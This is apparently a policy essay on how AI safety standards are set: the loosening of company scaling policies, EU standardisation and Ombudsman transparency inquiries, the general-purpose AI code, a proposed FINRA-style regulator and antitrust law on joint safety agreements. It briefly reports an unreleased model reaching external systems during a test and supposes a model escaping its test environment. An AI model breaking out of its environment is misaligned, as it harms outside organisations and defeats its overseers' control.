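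Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy kept a commitment to delay development when necessary, but only if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

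The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, on the ground that competition made such a promise useless. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises the company would not keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

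These cases support the claim that competition can weaken safety requirements, but not quite in the way the dilution argument describes. Competition between models gave Anthropic a reason to loosen its own text, and it did not leave a strict standards body for a lenient one. Having fewer overlapping AI standards would not have removed that reason, but a common requirement that also bound its competitors might have.

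### Signs that strict terms spread

If comparison led companies to improve their frameworks, a good clause in one framework should soon appear in others. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

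The gap was largest for governance, where the best practices combined would have earned 75%, while the median company scored 20%. This is surprising because copying governance rules requires no new science. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, promised a yearly outside audit of its compliance, and OpenAI described a board committee that could review management's decisions. Most of the other companies had adopted neither practice. The combined best practices reached only 39% on risk analysis, so there was less to copy. The scores measure companies' written policies, not how well they carried them out, and a single round of scoring cannot show whether the gap is closing.

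Developers have adopted common topics and vocabulary more readily than common risk limits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections to their frameworks in 2025 on harmful manipulation, misalignment and models that copy themselves. But the frameworks still differ in their risk thresholds and in how often they require tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk framework, frontier safety laws and METR's original proposal for scaling policies, but ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework both leave the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

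Detection has improved more clearly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements cover on-site work in a secure environment, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, so OpenAI may have been following a competitor's example. But OpenAI had also promised to accept outside scrutiny in the White House Accord two months earlier, so it is hard to separate the influence of competition from that of the government.

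Companies have sometimes acted more strictly than their frameworks might suggest. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, and that staff must stop a process if they cannot rule out a real alert within 30 minutes. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

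These expensive steps count against the idea that developers always choose the cheapest acceptable option. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework when it announced the changes, and the changes would be more likely to last if that version made them permanent requirements.

California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own safety framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. A company that pledged to block 99% of dangerous requests might be fined for blocking only 98%, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a pledge to use "appropriate safeguards".

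The evidence does not show a general race to the bottom. More companies have frameworks, the frameworks cover more dangers, and outsiders see more of what happens inside the companies. But several leading developers have loosened their firmest commitments, and strict limits have hardly spread between companies.

### How AI differs from timber and coffee

In forestry, the pressure to raise requirements came from the FSC standard, which the industry's critics had helped to write. AI has no equivalent with comparable reach. SaferAI and similar groups compare the frameworks, but they do not offer a rival label that customers could demand. Large retailers could also refuse to stock uncertified timber and buy from another supplier, while a business that wants one of the few most capable AI models has little choice.

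Checking is also harder for AI than for forestry. An inspector can walk through a forest and see whether a company has cut trees beside a river, but finding a dangerous capability takes specialised tests and often the developer's permission. The SFI also had years to respond to criticism, while a frontier developer may release several models before anyone has finished comparing the last set of frameworks.

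The market is also much more concentrated than the worked example assumes, so the example understates how much one company can matter. Suppose three of ten developers follow the strict standard. Without safeguards, one of the three would cause half of all harm, the other two 10% each, and the remaining seven 30% between them. The strict standard then cuts total harm by 42%. If the largest developer alone switches to the lax standard, that reduction shrinks by 20 percentage points. If the lax standard also attracts developers responsible for 40% of the other seven's harm, this restores only 2.4 points.

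Even a weighted average can mislead when the risk is deliberate misuse. A badly managed forest does not cancel the benefits of a well-managed one elsewhere, but an attacker can avoid well-protected AI models by using the least protected one. If four of five equally capable models refuse 99% of dangerous requests and the fifth refuses 80%, the average is about 95%, but an informed attacker will use the fifth. A lax standard that raised the fifth model to 90% would do more good than a strict one that raised the other four to 99.9%.

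That reasoning favours broad coverage over strict requirements, and it resembles the companies' argument for clauses about rivals. It does not apply to harm that a model causes without an attacker. If a model breaks out of its test environment and enters another organisation's systems, a competitor's weaker safeguards do not excuse the developer, because stricter controls of its own could have prevented the damage.

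## Public control over privately written standards

Competition has done little to spread strict limits among AI developers. Much therefore depends on what public authorities can do about privately written standards. Authorities can open the drafting to outsiders, reject or replace a finished standard, change who writes it, or limit what companies may agree among themselves.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry into JTC 21

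The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. The office can inspect documents and recommend changes, but it cannot order them.

The case began in December 2024, when the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether a process with no public minutes and no public list of participants allowed enough democratic control. In January 2025 the Commission replied that transparency was a key principle of the standards bodies and part of the code of conduct that participants hear about at every meeting. According to Euronews (2025), the group called it "deeply problematic" to delegate public policy on AI to a private body, because standards were being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights.

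In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk management and quality management. The group complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July. Six weeks later the Commission answered the request, saying that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for.

The complaint built on two rulings by the Court of Justice, which had held in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards form part of EU law and in *Public.Resource.Org* that the public must be able to read them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to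 the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she singled out a sentence in which the Commission had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". She found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect several documents, including a list of the committee members' names and affiliations.

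In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted its duty to monitor the drafting but still maintained that uncited drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not EU law. It concluded that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling therefore created no overriding public interest in disclosing them. It also argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so the EU's law on access to documents required it to refuse.

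The argument is coherent, but under it people would have a right to read the text only after the important choices have been made. The Commission replies that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. Commenting lets people object to a clause, but it doesn't help them find out which company asked for it.

The Commission had treated the ruling as excluding minutes and lists of participants. In her next letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, of 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on such documents. She asked for a meeting by mid-June on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

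Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

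The Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but her decision does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her jurisdiction, so she could only urge the Commission to press them on the issue.

### What openness would change

If drafts, comments and participants' affiliations were published, outsiders could test accusations of capture. Suppose the imagined bias standard lost its limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. Outsiders could see whether a statistician had objected to it or seven employees of one company had sent identical comments. The company would then have to defend its position in public, though this would not restore the limit.

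The Commission has some ways to bring this about. Its request for AI standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part. A future request could also ask for a breakdown of experts by employer and client, and the Digital Omnibus obliges the Commission to make further requests. The EU grants that the standards bodies receive could carry similar conditions. The standards bodies could refuse a request, but that would leave the Commission to write the technical rules itself.

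CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards. They point to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can use these to follow current projects, but not to find out who asked for a particular clause.

The main objection to publishing drafts is that standards bodies earn part of their income from sales, and people could use a nearly final draft instead of buying the standard. Experts may also speak less frankly if journalists can quote them, or move the real discussion outside the meeting. Both objections are weak when applied to a list of experts' employers and clients, since such a list is no substitute for a standard. The Commission nevertheless said that the effect of disclosing groups' composition on CEN-CENELEC's "business model would have to be assessed".

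The consumer organisation BEUC would intervene earlier, when legislators write the law. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, should examine whether a proposed law delegates lawmaking to standards bodies. It also recommends making laws detailed enough to leave those bodies little room for interpretation. If the AI Act had defined how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, JTC 21 would have had fewer political choices to make. However, legislators often leave terms broad because they cannot agree on a precise definition.

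### Free access to harmonised standards

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of CEN, which holds the copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

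On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's decision. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that under the rule of law people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

For AI, the ruling matters most to people who would never buy a standard. A woman rejected by hiring software could read the bias standard the provider relied on and check whether it required testing for the kind of discrimination she suspected. By the Commission's reasoning, the right to read standards now extends to EN 18286, which was cited in the Official Journal in October 2026.

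The ruling left unclear whether the EU must publish the standards in full or only release them on request, and whether they remain under copyright (Verfassungsblog, 2024). CEN and CENELEC maintained that the judgment did not call their copyright into question, while the applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System" (Euronews, 2024).

The objection about lost income is serious because, as *Is it really all about the money* explains, the standards bodies rely on sales to finance their work. If ten AI standards would each have sold 3,000 copies at €150, free access would cost the bodies €4.5 million. They could recover it by charging committee members higher fees, but that would drive out universities and consumer groups, which critics already say are underrepresented. A public subsidy would avoid this, but it would make private bodies more dependent on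 the Commission.

ISO and IEC sell the same standards worldwide, so a free European copy could cost them sales elsewhere. In December 2024 they sued the Commission. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) lists their complaints that the Commission failed to consult them before disclosure, did not assess separately whether an overriding public interest covered international standards, and did not consider the effect on international relations. If an ISO text must be given away once JTC 21 adopts it, ISO has a reason to keep its work out of harmonised standards. Europe would then write more standards of its own, and developers would face more fragmentation.

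A later judgment concerned methods in ISO standards that EU law requires people to apply. IBF Solutions, a product-safety company, reports that under the judgment, access to such standards must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory, and the EU legislator must bear the cost because it imposed the obligation. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment. It may not settle who pays for harmonised standards, which remain voluntary.

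American courts have approached the issue through copyright. In September 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org's non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use.

### Formal objections

A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection under Article 11 of the EU's standardisation regulation if it believes that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the law it is meant to support. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

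The Commission can withhold the presumption of conformity from part of a standard. In January 2015, after an objection about how much drivers of earth-moving machines could see from their seats, it cited the relevant standard but excluded the visibility requirements from the presumption. Manufacturers could still rely on the rest. Similarly, if an AI logging standard left out an event that human overseers needed to see, Parliament could object and the Commission could withdraw the presumption for that clause alone.

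This requires few resources and leaves the committee's other work intact. But a consumer group or trade union cannot lodge an objection itself and has to persuade a government or Parliament to act. The procedure also takes time, and providers may go on claiming the presumption until it ends. If the presumption is withdrawn, providers would have to work from the broad wording of the Act until the committee repaired the clause.

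### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission fill such a gap itself by adopting common specifications, which are technical rules approved by a committee of member states. A provider that follows them gains the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard. Otherwise, the provider must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The Commission can use this power only if two conditions hold. First, the standards bodies must have refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that depart from the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. Second, no standard on the matter has been cited in the Official Journal, and none is likely to be cited there within a reasonable time. The missed deadlines of 2025 met the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on how long a wait is considered reasonable.

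Yet in February 2026 the Commission had no plan to write any, and it would reconsider only if the finished standards did not satisfy the Act. It valued standards because they reflected the state of the art and agreement between industry and society, and it wanted to support JTC 21 so that providers could rely on the committee's work. It was also considering other help, such as guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

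This caution is reasonable. About a dozen officials helped review JTC 21's drafts, and writing rules on ten subjects would take far more people than commenting on them. Industry experts might stop volunteering if they expected the Commission to overrule them. European specifications could also diverge further from ISO's texts.

The Commission has already set numerical limits in another field. Its 2022 common specifications for high-risk diagnostic tests require, for example, that first-line HIV tests on blood donors correctly clear at least 99.5% of uninfected people. Diagnostic testing has a mature science that AI evaluation lacks, so the example is weak support for letting the Commission choose AI tests, but better support for letting it set the limits. If somebody has to decide how large a gap in shortlisting rates society should tolerate, the Commission and the member states have a stronger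 claim than a committee whose members' employers are secret.

Common specifications could be useful even if the Commission never adopted any, because a committee that thinks its standard could be replaced has a reason to finish on time and keep difficult clauses. The threat of replacement is hard to believe when the Commission says it has no plan to adopt common specifications. Drafting part of a specification on one subject, such as bias, would make the threat more credible with modest effort.

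### A code written by appointed experts

The EU's AI Act called for a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. About 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025, less than ten months after the first meeting.

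The main difference from ISO/IEC and European standards committees is that participants commented but did not vote. A developer that disliked a clause had to convince the chairs, who did not need its consent. The drafts were also public, unlike those committees' drafts, so outsiders could compare one version with the next.

Companies still had advantages. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that the chairs held separate workshops with model providers, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. The Commission could defend the workshops by arguing that providers would have to implement the code. Readers can compare drafts to see which clauses became weaker, but they can't always find out what providers told the chairs in the workshops.

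The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further on frontier models than any formal standard. Under its safety chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Many cases also require outside evaluation. However, each developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable, though it must justify that level to the AI Office. The independent experts who drafted the code covered dangers that SC 42 had left out, but like SC 42, they set no common limit on the risk a model may pose when released. Industry influence may be part of the reason. Another likely reason is that the experts had no agreed way to measure risk and so no basis for setting a limit.

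The code is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission could give the code general validity across the EU through an implementing act.

How much control the Commission has over the code's content is disputed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* describes a complaint that parts of the code did not match the Act. The Commission had held that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend particular provisions. The Ombudsman asked it to explain this position, give its reasons on the implementing act, and address concerns about energy consumption reporting. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome of what appears to be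 the same inquiry, on general-purpose models and energy, which ended in October 2026.

As with harmonised standards, the Commission says it can accept or reject the code but not rewrite it, so rejecting one weak clause would mean rejecting the strong ones too. It still had more influence over the code than over those standards, because it chose who wrote it. The objection to this model is that a Commission wanting a lenient code could appoint lenient chairs, and no national body would have a vote to stop it.

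### Supervised self-regulation

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act for a code to support. Proposals in 2026 for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI would instead let the industry write and enforce common rules under a government agency's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had earlier proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and companies must buy oversight from one of them. An earlier California bill, SB 813 of 2025, would originally have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in court, but it stalled.

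The natural comparison is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that oversees roughly 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes conduct rules, examines firms and punishes violations. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, publishes most of FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve them. Firms can appeal punishments to the SEC and then to the courts. FINRA's board has more directors from outside the industry than from within it.

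FINRA has most of the features that the White House Accord lacks:

| Feature | FINRA | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public | Companies that chose to sign |
| Who decides on the rules | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | Each company |
| Who checks | FINRA's own examiners | An auditor that the company hires |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None |
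| Who pays | All members, through compulsory fees | Each company pays its own auditor |

In the earlier example of the Accord's audits, a company that blocked 83% of dangerous biology requests passed and one that blocked 97% failed, because each had set its own minimum. A body like FINRA could set one minimum for both, say 95%, and send its own examiners to run the test. The first company would then fail and the second would pass. Compulsory membership would also weaken the excuse that a careless rival forces everyone to lower their safeguards. Central funding and assigned examiners resemble the changes that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

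Supporters can also argue that a private body could pay engineers more than a government agency can and change a technical rule faster than Congress can change a law. The companies already have the expertise and would have to fund the body themselves.

Critics have several replies, the first of which is that the body would have too few members. Expelling one brokerage out of 3,000 barely affects the market, but expelling one of six frontier developers would remove a product that millions of people, and perhaps the armed forces, use. A regulator that is unwilling to impose its heaviest penalty has less power in practice than on paper. The body would also depend on each member for funding. If six companies paid equal shares, each would supply a sixth of the budget.

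FINRA's record is also mixed. Its examiners and those of its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history. Madoff had earlier served on the predecessor's board. However, he ran the scheme through his advisory business, which was largely outside the examiners' jurisdiction. AI rules could leave a similar gap if they covered the release of models but not their use inside the companies that develop them.

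The arrangement depends on a capable public agency with authority over the private body. The SEC has thousands of staff and can change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. CAISI, the centre at NIST, knows how to test frontier models but is not a regulator, so Congress would have to give it or another agency the power to approve rules and hear appeals. Without such an agency, the organisation would in effect be a trade association that writes rules. The Constitution probably also bars a private body from exercising some powers without government oversight. For that reason, a federal appeals court in November 2024 stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body that wanted to block a dangerous release within hours would therefore need a government official ready to confirm the order just as quickly.

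### When competitors may agree on a standard

Competition law regulates agreements between competitors, including the standards they write together. It usually allows technical standards because they help products work together and let buyers compare them. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standardisation agreement normally does not restrict competition if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, the standard is voluntary, and everyone can access it on fair terms.

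American courts judge most standard-setting under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. They condemn some agreements, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output, without weighing their effects. Two developers that agree on how to measure a model's answers to dangerous biology questions are probably acting lawfully. An agreement that neither will release a new model before March limits output, so its lawfulness is much less certain.

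Competition law can also work against capture. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a vote on the National Electrical Code, a private code that many states and cities had written into law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join the association that owned the code and vote against plastic at its 1980 meeting, where plastic lost by four votes. The Court held that the largest steel producer could not escape liability by calling its conduct lobbying of government. A developer that packed an AI committee to shut out a safer rival would also risk liability.

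Antitrust law is less helpful when a standard is merely weak, because someone who sues normally has to show harm to competition. If every member of a committee agreed to drop a costly bias test, no competitor would suffer, and job applicants rejected by a biased system would have a poor antitrust case.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced the antitrust risks for standards bodies. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to their standard-setting. If a body notifies the antitrust authorities of its activities, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, rather than the usual triple. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus.

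The Act does not give this protection to participating companies, so it would do little for the Accord's signatories. Their regular meetings to develop standards follow none of the required procedures, and even if the six took their drafts to a qualifying body, only that body would be protected. The procedural requirement also gives standards bodies a reason to stay open and balanced.

### The slowdown lawsuit and the case for an exemption

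On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). If the subscribers are right, they have been paying for worse products than competition would have produced.

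Anyone bringing an antitrust case will have difficulty proving that there was an agreement. Four executives who each say that AI is moving too fast may just hold the same opinion, and American courts require more than parallel behaviour. A company may also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it paused the release of new advanced models in November. The legal risk grows if companies discuss timing privately or make one pause conditional on another.

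A safety motive would be a weak defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is dangerous. This is a problem for AI safety because the main benefit of a joint delay would go to people outside the market, such as those who would otherwise be victims of an attack. A court that looks only at competition would not count that benefit.

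Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of cooperation. Under the present rules, and with reasonable legal advice, companies can share a method for testing safeguards or warn one another about a new attack. A binding promise that nobody will release a model until it passes a common test is harder to defend under antitrust law, but it would stop the least careful developer from determining how quickly the others release models.

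Opponents of an antitrust exemption fear that it would also protect other agreements. Discussing the cost of safeguards is close to discussing prices, and a minimum standard that only six large companies can afford would keep smaller rivals out. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (November 2026), a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

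Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter, in advance, whether it intends to challenge a plan. But such a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Encouragement from the White House does not give companies immunity either. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, even if officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

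The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a model for something in between. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An AI version could cover agreed safety tests and release conditions, exclude prices and customers, and expire unless Congress renewed it. To gain the protection, companies would have to let officials attend every meeting, which the Accord did not require.
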